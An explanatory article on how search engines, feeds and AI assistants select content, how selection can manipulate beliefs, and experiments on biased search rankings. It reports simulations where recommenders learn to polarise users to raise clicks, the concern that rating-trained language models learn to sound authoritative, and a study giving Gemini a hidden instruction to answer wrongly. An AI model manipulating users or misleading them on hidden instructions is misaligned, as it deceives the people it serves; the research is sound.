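# How search engines, recommendation feeds and AI assistants shape opinions, and why their influence is hard to trace

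## How search engines, feeds and AI assistants decide what people see

Search engines, recommendation feeds and AI assistants select information for people from far more material than anyone could look through. A search engine, such as Google or Bing, takes a query and returns a list of links to web pages. In a recommendation feed, such as the main page of TikTok or the For You tab on X, software called a recommender system selects and orders items without a query from the user. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, answers questions in prose. It runs on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text.

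Search engines, feeds and AI assistants leave out nearly everything, and the little they show can change what a person believes about a medicine or a candidate for office. Researchers who have tried to measure this effect disagree about how often it happens and how strong it is. Researchers and ordinary users alike can seldom find out how a search result, post or AI answer got onto the screen, largely because companies, or software they have tuned, make choices at many points that users can't see.

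### How many people use them

Google shows an AI Overview, an answer written by a language model, at the top of many results pages. EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* reports that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, by Google's own count. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's assistant app has since passed one billion. These figures measure reach, since a monthly count normally includes people who saw the feature once and scrolled past it.

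Surveys come closer to measuring what people do, though they rely on memory. Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026) uses an August 2026 survey of 5,166 US adults, in which 88% said they get news on phones, computers or tablets at least sometimes and 63% said the same of television. Wang and Reed's *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (2026) uses the same survey and reports that seven in ten get news from search engines at least sometimes. Feeds matter most to young adults. Matsa's *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (2026) reports that one US adult in five regularly gets news on TikTok, but that the share among adults under 30 has risen from 9% in 2020 to 39%. Pew Research Center's *Americans turn to news organizations, search engines and social media* reports that in December 2025, 36% of US adults went first to a news organisation they preferred when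 a story broke, 28% to a search engine and 19% to social media.

People see AI answers mainly through search, often without asking for them. In the August survey, 59% of US adults said they came across AI summaries in search results often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) leaves open whether the summaries had become more common or people had become better at noticing them. Far fewer Americans get news from chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% do so at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never do and 1% prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news.

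Surveys in other countries have found similar results. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026) summarises a nine-country study from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford. In the week before the survey, 57% of respondents had seen or used AI answers in search, and 38% had used generative AI to get information, up from 11% in 2024. Only 9% had used it for news, though that was three times the 2024 share. A wider survey in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% used chatbots for news each week, with 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. These percentages differ from Haner's 15% because "at least sometimes" is a looser test than "last week". Together, the surveys show that chatbots are a small but fast-growing source of news, and that the AI answers above search results reach far more people.

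### Search engines

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. According to Google's guide for site owners, there is no central register of web pages, so the company uses programs called crawlers to follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find. Software determines which sites the crawlers visit, how often, and how many pages they download from each. Searchers don't see these settings. Site owners can also keep pages from being crawled by blocking the crawlers or requiring a login.

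The search engine then stores what its crawlers found in a database called the index. Google's software analyses each page, groups pages with similar content and picks one page from each group, which is the one searchers will normally see. A news report that dozens of sites have copied may therefore appear under the name of a single site, which may not be the one that wrote it. Google does not promise to index every page it processes, and it may leave out pages that it judges to be of low quality.

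The query matters only once the index is built. The index covers hundreds of billions of pages and other items, and thousands or even millions may match a query, according to Google's account for the general public. To rank the matches, the engine scores them and sorts them by score, so a few come first and most go unseen. Relevance depends on hundreds of factors, which can include the user's location, language and device. The guide for site owners lists factors like these but not how much each one counts.

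Personalisation means selecting results using data about the individual user, such as location, past clicks or earlier chats. It is useful in Google's own example, a search for bicycle repair shops, which should give different results in Paris and in Hong Kong. But two people who make the same political query may also get different results, and neither can tell from a single list what caused the difference.

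The last step is layout. Google adapts the page to the query, so "bicycle repair shops" is likely to bring up local results and "modern bicycle" is more likely to bring up pictures. Google does not take payment for a higher rank, but it sells advertisements that appear on the same page. It also decides when an AI Overview appears above the links. Google has said in general terms that it withholds these overviews on sensitive or fast-moving topics, and the Reuters Institute observed that it shows a row of news stories instead for some breaking-news queries. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) points out that Google has not published the exact criteria. Layout deserves as much suspicion as ranking. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which users gave most of their attention to the top results and in which a direct answer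 on the page discouraged them from looking further.

### Recommendation feeds

A feed has no query to match, so the software relies on what the company knows about the user, such as the accounts they follow, the posts they liked and how long they stayed on a video. The simplest design, a chronological feed, uses only the list of followed accounts. It shows their posts newest first, so a user can work out why any post is there. Most large platforms now open on a more complicated feed.

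The software first gathers candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others come from strangers and are chosen because they resemble things that held the user's attention before. X, formerly Twitter, merges the two in its For You feed. It released the feed's code in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). A post that isn't selected as a candidate can't appear in the feed, however well it would have scored.

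A trained model then estimates, for every candidate, how likely this particular user is to react in each of several ways: to like the post, reply to it, share it, watch it to the end, or perhaps block its author. The general word for such measurable reactions is engagement. The company gives each reaction a weight, and the software adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

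Reactions that the company wants more of get positive weights. Blocks and reports get negative ones, which push a post down.

An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. People argue with post A, but they like post B and move on. Suppose a like has weight 1, a reply weight 10 and a share weight 5.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of a like | 0.10 | 0.20 |
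| Predicted probability of a reply | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Predicted probability of a share | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Score with weights 1, 10 and 5 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Score with the reply weight cut to 5 | 0.25 | 0.275 |

Post A's first score is 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.35, which puts it at the top. Then an engineer cuts the reply weight from 10 to 5, and B overtakes it. (With these probabilities, the order flips at a reply weight of about 6.7.) A hidden setting has changed what the user sees, even though the posts and the user are the same. Because the same weights can apply to everyone, the change may have affected millions of feeds at about the same time.

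Rankings are personalised because the predicted probabilities differ between users. A second invented user seldom replies to anything, so the predicted chance that they reply to post A is 0.01 instead of 0.02. With the original weights, A now scores 0.25 and B still scores 0.30, so this user sees B first. B also came first when the engineer changed the weight, so the two cases can't be told apart from the screen alone.

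The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, a commentary on the ranking formula that Twitter published in 2023, notes that platforms adjust their weights frequently and that the published file had already changed once since its release, so a list of weights is accurate only for a particular date. The commentary also found a high weight on predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested", and concluded that users could improve their feeds by giving more of this feedback. This gives users some control, though they still have to guess what each click will do.

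The weights are the easiest hidden choice to explain, but perhaps not the most important. The company also chooses which reactions to predict. A formula based only on reactions doesn't account for whether a post is true or whether the user will later be glad to have seen it, so the company would have to add terms for those. Further rules apply after the scoring, such as removing posts the user has already seen or making room for advertisements.

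### AI assistants

An AI assistant can answer using only what its language model learned in training. For questions about facts or current events, most assistants now search first. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches documents and the language model writes an answer based on them.

The process usually starts with rewriting the user's question. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, breaks one question into many related searches and writes a single response with links. The search engine therefore no longer receives the user's own words. In a hypothetical example, someone who asks whether raw milk is safe might set off searches about disease outbreaks, health benefits, or both, and the mix affects which pages come back.

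The search then runs much as it would for a person, with the same hidden choices about crawling, indexing and ranking. The software picks passages from the results and gives them to the language model. A passage may be only a few sentences from a long page, so it can leave out an important qualification in the next paragraph. The model then writes an answer from these passages. If they disagree, the answer may report the disagreement or confidently present only one side, and a reader who does not open the sources cannot tell which has happened.

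Bink and colleagues built a version small enough to follow from end to end for an experiment. Participants searched for the answer to a health question, such as whether traction helps lower back pain, and a commercial search service supplied the results. The researchers' software passed the short extracts that accompany search results to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, which wrote an overview for the top of the page. To detect people who relied on the overview alone, the researchers also gave the model an instruction, hidden from participants, to give the wrong answer when someone tried to get a direct answer to the study's medical question. This instruction was enough to override the ordinary search extracts the model had been given.

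Commercial assistants also have hidden instructions, though for more legitimate purposes. Their makers specify the tone, topics to avoid and how to handle disputed questions, and the software places these instructions before the user's question every time. Some companies publish part of them. Training also influences the answers and is harder to inspect, because the model may fill a gap between two retrieved passages with something it learned from text that nobody can now identify. The makers chose the training text and which kinds of answer to reward.

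Several AI assistants store details from earlier chats, such as the user's job or a remark about politics, and supply them to the model along with later questions, so two people can type the same words and get different answers. Comparing these answers is much harder than comparing two feeds, which are lists of separate posts, because the wording of an AI answer can vary from one attempt to the next even for the same person.

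The three systems are also becoming harder to separate. *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) describes AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search as merging into one product. Both a search engine and an AI assistant can therefore shape what a person sees after a single Google query.

### Where did this come from, and why was it shown to me?

Provenance is the record of where a claim or item came from and why a system selected it for a particular user. Knowing one of these doesn't tell the user the other. A link to a hospital's website may accurately show where a piece of advice came from, but it doesn't explain why the reader got that page instead of one from an equally reputable hospital that advises something different. A label on a post that reads "because you follow cycling" at least partly explains why the post was selected, but it doesn't show where the post's author got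 the claim.

Search engines show fairly clearly where information comes from, since every ordinary result carries an address. Feeds show it less clearly, because the name on a post identifies only the account that posted it, which may have copied the words or video from somewhere else. AI answers show it least clearly, because one sentence can combine two web pages with something the model learned in training, and a citation covers only the pages. In the Reuters Institute's survey, people who clicked through from chatbots to news sources were more likely than users of search or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about the source.

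In all three, it is hard to tell why an item was selected. Even when an AI Overview names its sources, it can be hard to tell why those sources were chosen. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the web domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query. Explaining why a post came first also requires knowing which posts it beat, and users do not see those. In the invented feed, a user looking at post A has no reason to suspect that post B was close behind, or that a reply weight of 6 would have put B first.

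The company that runs the feed could find out which term in the sum put A ahead, because it holds the weights and can log the predicted probabilities. It might not be able to explain in plain words why its model expected a reply. For an AI answer, the company that runs the assistant can log the searches, the retrieved passages, its own instructions and the stored memories, but these logs don't show what the training text contributed.

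## How selection can change beliefs, and when it is manipulation

A selection can mislead people even when every item in it is true. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tells another person about real, recent plane crashes to keep them from flying. The listener goes wrong by treating the crashes as a fair picture of flying. Users of search engines, feeds and AI assistants are in much the same position, because they see what the software selected and have little idea what it left out.

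### Ten true articles

Suppose that ten accurate articles exist on whether a food supplement improves memory, five with evidence for the claim and five with evidence against it. A reader starts out 50% confident in the claim, which is the same as odds of 1 to 1. Each article in favour doubles the reader's odds and each article against halves them:

odds after reading = odds before reading × 2^(articles for − articles against)

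A reader who sees all ten articles multiplies the odds by 2^0, which is 1, and stays at 50%. If a search engine shows only four articles for the claim and one against, a reader who takes these five as representative multiplies the odds by 2^3 and reaches 8 to 1, or 89%. The reader calculates correctly but is wrong about how the five articles were selected.

A reader who knows that this search engine always shows four results for the supplement and one against stays at 50%. The mix would have been the same if the supplement were useless, so it is no evidence of whether the supplement works. Disclosure matters because it determines whether a reader knows the mix is fixed.

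Many people are probably somewhere in between and vaguely suspect that the ranking is rigged. The same example also gives a figure for them.

| Reader's initial suspicion that the search engine fixes the mix | Confidence in the claim after seeing four for and one against |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% |

These figures assume that a typical article supports a true claim two times in three and a false claim one time in three, so each supporting article doubles the odds that the claim is true. A fair sample of five articles would split four to one in favour about 33% of the time if the claim were true, and 4% of the time if it were false. A rigged ranking produces that split every time. Seeing the split should therefore make the reader more suspicious of the ranking, which is why a small initial doubt has such a large effect.

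Knowing the selection rule helps a reader avoid a false conclusion, but it doesn't recover the evidence that the search engine left out. If nine of the ten articles had supported the claim, a reader of all ten would have reached odds of 256 to 1, while the reader who knew about the fixed mix would still be at 50%. To do better, that reader would need to know what was in the whole pool and whether the articles were independent, since five copies of one press release should double the odds only once.

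Making recommendations easier to check can leave consumers worse off. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (Gao and Ma, 2026) models a platform that knows a product's quality and may want to recommend it regardless. Consumers can check the quality, but doing so takes attention. Easier checking never increases false recommendations if the platform cannot commit to a policy in advance. If it can commit, easier checking may increase them and harm consumers, for instance when some consumers are sophisticated and others are naive. Roughly, the platform may do better by giving up on careful consumers and exploiting the rest. The model assumes that anyone who checks learns the product's quality for certain, which is seldom possible with a disputed political claim.

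### Manipulation as hidden influence

The reader at 89% has a mistaken picture of the evidence, but that doesn't mean anyone manipulated them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on a person's decisions that exploits weaknesses in how that person decides. These weaknesses may be common to most people, such as the tendency to go along with a majority, or personal, such as a teenager's insecurity on a bad day. An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by thinking about what was affecting them.

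This separates manipulation from persuasion, which openly offers reasons a person can evaluate, and from coercion, which openly removes a person's other acceptable options. Deception is one kind of manipulation, but a manipulator can also exploit emotions or mental shortcuts without planting a false belief. Susser and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence can take it into account when they decide, as the reader who knows about the fixed mix does.

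One of their examples resembles ranking. They consider a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified by the benefit, because it relies on people taking whatever is in front of them. They don't think this of nutrition labels, which help people reflect. A search engine that moves a page to the top is more like the cafeteria than the label, at least when users can't find out why the page is there.

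The same five articles can reach a reader in several ways. If the supplement's maker secretly pays for the mix and counts on readers trusting whatever comes first, that is manipulation. If a campaign group publishes the five under its own name, it is attempting persuasion, and readers know who chose the articles. Bias is a systematic lean that nobody has to intend. For example, the software might prefer pages with many links, and the favourable articles might happen to have more. If a fault drops five articles at random, that is an error, and it could just as easily have favoured the other side. A reader who trusts the page may end up at 89% in all of these cases, so ruling out manipulation doesn't show that a selection is harmless.

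Researchers don't use "manipulation" and "persuasion" consistently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion and calls the kind that openly gives reasons "rational persuasion". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and acknowledges that experts disagree about how to distinguish it from legitimate influence. Hardly anyone fully understands how a feed ranks posts, so a strict reading of "full" would make almost any purposeful ranking manipulative.

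### Manipulation in plain sight

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that people often manipulate each other openly. A father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt, even though his tactic is obvious. Klenk also describes Marianne, an imaginary moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's software favours posts that stir up emotion. She knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her, but she still becomes angrier at the left and the media. Her case shows a weakness in the ten-article example, because a reader who knows that a selection is skewed can correct a probability but may still be just as angry.

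Klenk also objects more generally that if manipulation must be hidden, whether a car dealer manipulated a buyer depends on whether the buyer noticed. That seems to put part of the blame on victims, and it encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. Defenders could reply that the manipulator only has to try to hide the influence. This resolves the car dealer case but not Marianne's, because the people provoking her barely try to hide it.

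Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if they aim to make a person do, think or feel something without caring whether their method helps that person see reasons for it. This fits a feed that ranks posts purely by predicted likes and replies, because the ranking formula has no term for whether a post gives the user good reasons. The definition also covers parents who distract a small child instead of explaining. Klenk accepts this, and treats whether manipulation is wrong as a separate question.

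### When nobody intends it

Both definitions require someone with an aim, but an engineer who adjusts a feed to increase replies may not want to change anyone's politics. Carroll and colleagues therefore examine manipulation by AI systems whose designers did not intend it. They describe it along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to change a person when doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. The incentive alone is not manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. Intent here means that the system's behaviour reflects some process of planning how to reach an objective. This definition does not imply that the machine has a mind, and designers remain responsible. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition of manipulation that left it out would include harmful behaviour that a system produced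 once by chance while trying actions at random.

They lean towards Susser and colleagues on covertness. They argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Marianne fits neither description well, since she resents the influence but could close the app. Harm is perhaps the hardest dimension to apply, because deciding whether a change in someone's political views has harmed them is itself a political judgement.

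*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could handle missing intent by looking at the intentions of the designers or users, the purpose of the product, or the effects that a company could have foreseen, as in negligence. Foreseeability seems the most workable for feeds, since a company that tests its ranking changes has some evidence of their effects. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) leaves open whether words such as "manipulation" apply at all to AI output that no human intention explains.

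### Why changing the user can pay

The worry about unintended manipulation rests on a formal argument. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender system whose designers measure it by how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can score better by improving its predictions, but also if its recommendations change the users, or drive some of them away, so that those who remain are easier to predict. The designers wanted only better predictions, but their measure rewards both.

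How far ahead the system optimises makes a large difference. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, include a simulated user who initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. Software that pursues only the next click shows this user left-wing posts every time and can expect 12 clicks from 30 posts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that eight right-wing posts would annoy the user so much that they then clicked on 75% of left-wing posts. The eight posts earn 0.8 clicks and the other 22 earn 16.5, for a total of 17.3. With n posts in all, spending k of them on changing the user pays whenever

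(n − k) × (later rise in click rate) > k × (clicks lost per post in the meantime)

With these numbers, a rise of about 11 percentage points is enough.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether an algorithm would find such a strategy. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Their software recommended 30 left-wing, centrist or right-wing posts to each of five kinds of simulated user. For left-wing users, it learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked, the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing posts, and the second half showing them left-wing posts that they were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise centrists, so it showed them posts that matched their existing tastes.

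The researchers built a crucial assumption into the simulation, that posts from the opposing side make users more attached to their own. They based this on studies of social media users but simplified it heavily. They also found that a crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten posts and then stuck with whatever had worked best, earned similar rewards. They find the result more worrying because of this, since the software kept learning to polarise people when it could have done about as well otherwise. It also suggests that avoiding the strategy would have reduced the rewards only slightly, at least in this small simulation.

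Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found a larger loss of engagement when a system was trained to avoid shifting its users' preferences. In their simulation, a system that optimised for long-run engagement scored 7.49, against 5.71 for one that considered only the next step. When the researchers scored the same recommendations by the preferences users had held at the start, the long-run system fell to −0.08 and the next-step system to 1.99. The long-run system's users had become engaged with material that had no value by their original preferences. Penalising such shifts in the long-run system's training raised its score by the original preferences to 6.21 but lowered engagement to 5.28, a loss of about 30%, which would matter to a company that sells advertising.

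The conditions in this simulation also favoured finding an effect. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable and deliberately chose a setting in which a long-run system would act on its incentive to change people. They warn that not all real settings are like this.

The feed formula described earlier, which adds up predicted reactions to each post, is short-sighted in this sense, but that offers less protection than it seems to. In a simulation, Krueger and colleagues trained 20 simple news recommenders side by side, regularly replacing the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. The simulation assumed that seeing an article always increases interest in its topic, so some change in users' interests was inevitable. But their interests changed faster and further with this competition than without it, even though none of the recommenders planned ahead. Companies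 that try out several versions of a feed and keep whichever retains the most users may be creating similar competition. Carroll and colleagues also noted in 2023 that large platforms seemed to be considering a switch to long-run measures, partly to reduce clickbait, and that this could make manipulation harder to detect.

They extend the argument to language models. Companies often train these models on human ratings of their answers, which rewards the answers people approve of. People may approve of a wrong answer because it sounds confident, so a model could learn to sound authoritative without anyone asking for it.

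### The filter bubble as a testable claim

Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in a 2011 book. People use it loosely, but it can be stated as the hypothesis that personalisation narrows the range of views each person sees, compared with what they would see without it, and that this makes people's opinions more extreme or further apart.

The claims about exposure and opinions need separate tests, because one can be true and the other false. Audits test exposure, for example by giving a search engine the same query from different accounts or by comparing a person's ranked feed with their chronological one. Comparing the feed with a balanced set of articles would not isolate the effect of ranking, because people also choose whom to follow. If accounts with opposite politics get nearly the same results, there is no filter bubble for that system and that query. To test the effect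 on opinions, researchers have to change what people see and then measure their attitudes, as field experiments have done.

The simulations show that audiences can become more extreme for different reasons, so a test needs care. The filter-bubble hypothesis is usually that people become more extreme by seeing too much of their own side, but in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation this happens when they see the other side, so a more varied feed could make matters worse. In Krueger and colleagues' model, inflammatory articles can also drive moderate readers away, which leaves a more extreme audience on average even if nobody has changed their mind. Distinguishing this from persuasion requires a study that follows the same individuals over time.

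### What platforms want from a recommendation

A company may want more than engagement from its recommendations. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) starts from a benchmark of independent advice and lists fifteen other objectives that can lead a platform to depart from it. The table puts their categories in plain words.

| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Immediate value | earning from other firms' sales; selling the platform's own offers; extracting more value from users; paid recommendations; creating space for advertisements; learning users' preferences |
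| Future value | keeping users engaged and returning; shaping how users perceive things; steering demand for operational reasons; making users depend on the company's other services; protecting the platform's position as a gateway |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | persuasion on behalf of third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; the platform's integrity and safety |

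Few of these objectives directly concern what people believe about the world, but the commercial ones can still change beliefs as a side effect. For example, a platform that earns a commission on the memory supplement may give more prominence to articles that praise it. Departing from the benchmark of independent advice is not always bad for users. A platform may push down a popular but dangerous video to keep them safe.

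Outsiders can rarely work out the objective from the ranking. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, point out that a difference in prominence does not by itself show why it exists or that it causes harm. They also reject an unfiltered list as the benchmark, since selection is part of the service. Sellers also adapt to the ranking rule, and allowing for this can turn an estimated benefit into a harm or the reverse. Publishers presumably adapt too. If a search engine favours articles that praise the supplement, writers will produce more of them, and the pool will no longer be split five against five.

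Objectives also change. In January 2026, OpenAI decided to introduce advertising in ChatGPT. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, argues that advertising gives AI assistants the same incentives that degraded social media, and that the risks will be much harder for users and regulators to detect in assistants.

### How large is the effect?

Theory can't answer this, because its results depend on assumed numbers. The 89% in the ten-article example comes from assuming that each article doubles or halves the odds. If each article moved the odds by only 10%, the same one-sided page would take a reader from 50% to 57%. The simulations depend just as heavily on numbers the researchers chose, such as how much an opposing post polarises a user. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".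 Measuring it requires changing what real people see and checking what they believe afterwards.

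## Laboratory experiments with biased search results

Search results are probably the easiest kind of selection to test in a laboratory, because researchers can give everyone the same pages and change only the order. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, cite an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine, in which the first result drew 32.5% of clicks, the second 17.6%, and the first page as a whole 91.5%. Click counts alone don't show that people favour high-ranked results because of their position, since a good search engine puts the best page first and people may be choosing it for its quality.

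The break between pages gives better evidence that position itself affects clicks. The last result on the first page drew 140% more clicks than the first result on the second page, although the search engine had ranked them next to each other and so presumably scored them as about equally relevant. Eye-tracking studies also found that people scan a list from the top and look longest at the highest results, even when lower ones are more relevant. The advantage of being listed first predates search engines. Candidates gain votes when their names come first on a ballot, by 15% in one experiment.

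### The 2015 experiments

Epstein and Robertson tested whether a search engine could use this habit to change votes. In five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the US and India, they found that voters moved towards the candidate whom the ranking favoured. They called this the "search engine manipulation effect".

The first three experiments each involved 102 people in San Diego. The researchers asked them about the 2010 Australian election, between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, because Americans were unlikely to have a view on it. Participants read short biographies, rated both candidates and said how they would vote. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on Kadoodle, a mock search engine with 30 real search results on five pages. Afterwards they answered the same questions.

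One randomly chosen group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last. Another group saw the reverse order, and a third saw a ranking that favoured neither. Kadoodle let everyone open all 30 pages, whereas the search engine in the ten-article example left some articles out. But people searched for less than 11 minutes on average and spent most of that time on the first page of results.

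In the first experiment, a quarter of those who saw a biased ranking showed signs of noticing the bias. To disguise it in the second, the researchers swapped the 4th result with the 27th, so that one of the six results on the first page favoured the other candidate. In the third they swapped the 3rd with the 28th, and nobody showed any sign of noticing. This measure of awareness is crude, because the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" participants and then searched the comments for terms that suggested bias. They accept that they probably missed some people who had noticed.

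The fourth experiment repeated the third online, with 2,100 people from all 50 US states. For the fifth, the researchers recruited 2,150 undecided, English-speaking voters during India's 2014 national election, before they had voted, and showed each of them a ranking that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. These voters rated their familiarity with each candidate at about 8 out of 10, while the San Diego participants had averaged 1.4 for the Australian candidates. No group saw a neutral ranking.

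### What a 37% shift means

The headline figures use a measure that Epstein and Robertson call vote manipulation power. It is the percentage rise in the number of people who choose the favoured candidate:

vote manipulation power = (supporters after − supporters before) / supporters before

If 50 people in 100 support the favoured candidate before searching and 69 do afterwards, the measure gives 38%, but only 19 people in 100 have switched to that candidate. In the US online experiment, the number of supporters rose from 701 to 961 of the 1,400 people who saw a biased ranking, an increase of 37.1%, or 18.6 percentage points.

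| Experiment | People who saw a biased ranking | Percentage rise in votes for the favoured candidate | Rise in percentage points | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 68 | 48.4% | 22.1 | 75% |
| San Diego, 4th result swapped | 68 | 63.3% | 27.9 | 85% |
| San Diego, 3rd result swapped | 68 | 36.7% | 16.2 | 100% |
| US online | 1,400 | 37.1% | 18.6 | 91.4% |
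| India | 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6 | 99.5% |

In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects that this measure adds up the gains of rival candidates, though a real manipulator would help only one, and that it can exceed 100%. If support goes from 200 people to 420, for example, the measure gives 110%, which cannot be a share of voters. Zweig is right that Epstein and Robertson are wrong to describe it as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. Adding up the gains is less of a problem, because the measure also adds up the candidates' initial supporters, which makes it a kind of average.

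In the US online experiment, the average gain combined different results for the two candidates. Gillard gained 24.6 points from a favourable ranking and Abbott only 12.6. But Gillard also gained 6.3 points in the neutral group, so the pages themselves seem to have helped her. After adjusting for this, a favourable ranking added 18 to 19 points for either candidate. This effect is large, and the sample was big enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

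The effect in India was much smaller, between 2 and 4 points depending on the candidate, but it appears to be real. Support for Modi rose from 57% to 61% in the group whose ranking favoured him and fell by about two points in each of the other groups.

Epstein and Robertson also report 19.8% for India, a figure that leaves out 56 people who moved away from the favoured candidate. They argue that a search engine could learn which voters react against a biased ranking and avoid showing it to them. But some of the 56 may have wavered for reasons unrelated to the ranking. Leaving them out while keeping people who wavered towards the favoured candidate makes ordinary indecision look like persuasion.

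An even larger figure, 80%, comes from moderate Republicans in the US online experiment. They were the most responsive of the many groups the researchers compared, and Zweig points out that anyone who checks enough small groups will find an extreme one by chance. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a 2025 paper in the same series, still summarises the 2015 result as a shift of between 20% and 80% of undecided voters.

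### Replication and warnings

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson, David Lazer and Christo Wilson repeated the experiment and tested whether warnings would protect people. They recruited 3,600 people online, mostly Americans, just before the 2015 British election between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. Without a warning, votes for the candidate the search results favoured rose by 39.0%, close to the earlier 37.1%.

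Some participants saw a banner above the results that warned of bias and named the favoured candidate, which cut the rise to 22.1%. Others saw the banner and a label beside each result showing which candidate it favoured, which cut the rise to 13.8%. In percentage points, the effect fell from 19.1 to 11.0 with the banner alone and to 6.5 with both. Only rankings that alternated between the candidates, and so had hardly any bias left, removed the effect completely.

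In the ten-article example, a reader who knew how the search engine had set the mix of articles drew no conclusion from it. The participants here were told about the bias on the page, but some still shifted their opinions. They may not have believed the banner, or may have found the pages persuasive anyway. The labels probably helped more because they showed people where to find the opposing view, and people who saw them opened more of the lower results.

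Noticing the bias without a warning gave no such protection. Among people who saw no banner, those whose comments showed awareness of the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate (67.9%) than the rest (36.8%). Epstein and colleagues suggest that people thought a candidate must be good if even the search engine preferred them. However, only about 8% of participants showed awareness, and closer readers may have been both more likely to notice the bias and more affected by the pages.

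The effect also extends beyond candidates. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested 1,137 Americans without strong views on artificial intelligence, fracking or whether people are born gay. Support for the view favoured by the search results rose by 25.0% on AI, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on whether people are born gay. The rise on AI was from 124 to 155 of 246 participants, or 12.6 percentage points. People whose results stressed the dangers of AI accounted for about four fifths of the movement on the rating scale. The AI answers date from March 2016, so they may not reflect current views.

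Much of the evidence for large shifts comes from Epstein's own institute, the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), for example, reported a 44.1% rise among 208 people who saw an ordinary biased ranking. Other teams have also found that people adopt the favoured view, for example on vaccination and medical treatments, but they used different designs.

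### Is it the order or the reading?

A biased ranking could change opinions because people give more weight to pages that rank high, or because they open more pages from the favoured side. In the earlier experiments both could happen at once, because one side dominated the first page. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two effects in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They gave 364 people with mild opinions ten search results, five on each side of a question such as whether zoos should exist, and varied only how strongly the order favoured one side.

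About 70% of participants changed their opinion by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but the amount of change was about the same however biased the order of the results was. In a statistical test, the evidence that the order had no effect was about 8.6 times as strong as the evidence that it had one. The pages people opened seemed to matter more, as those who clicked on a larger share of supporting pages tended to become more supportive (correlation 0.34).

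This result is weaker than it appears, because the main test measured how far people moved but not in which direction. It would not have detected a ranking that pushed people towards the favoured side without making them move further overall. When Draws and colleagues looked at direction under the most biased ranking, people who saw supporting pages first had moved 0.50 points towards support, and people who saw opposing pages first had moved 0.17 points away from it. They had not planned this comparison, so it is only a hint. It fits the explanation that ranking works mainly by determining what people read, since supporting pages made up 74% of clicks when they came first and 32% when opposing pages did.

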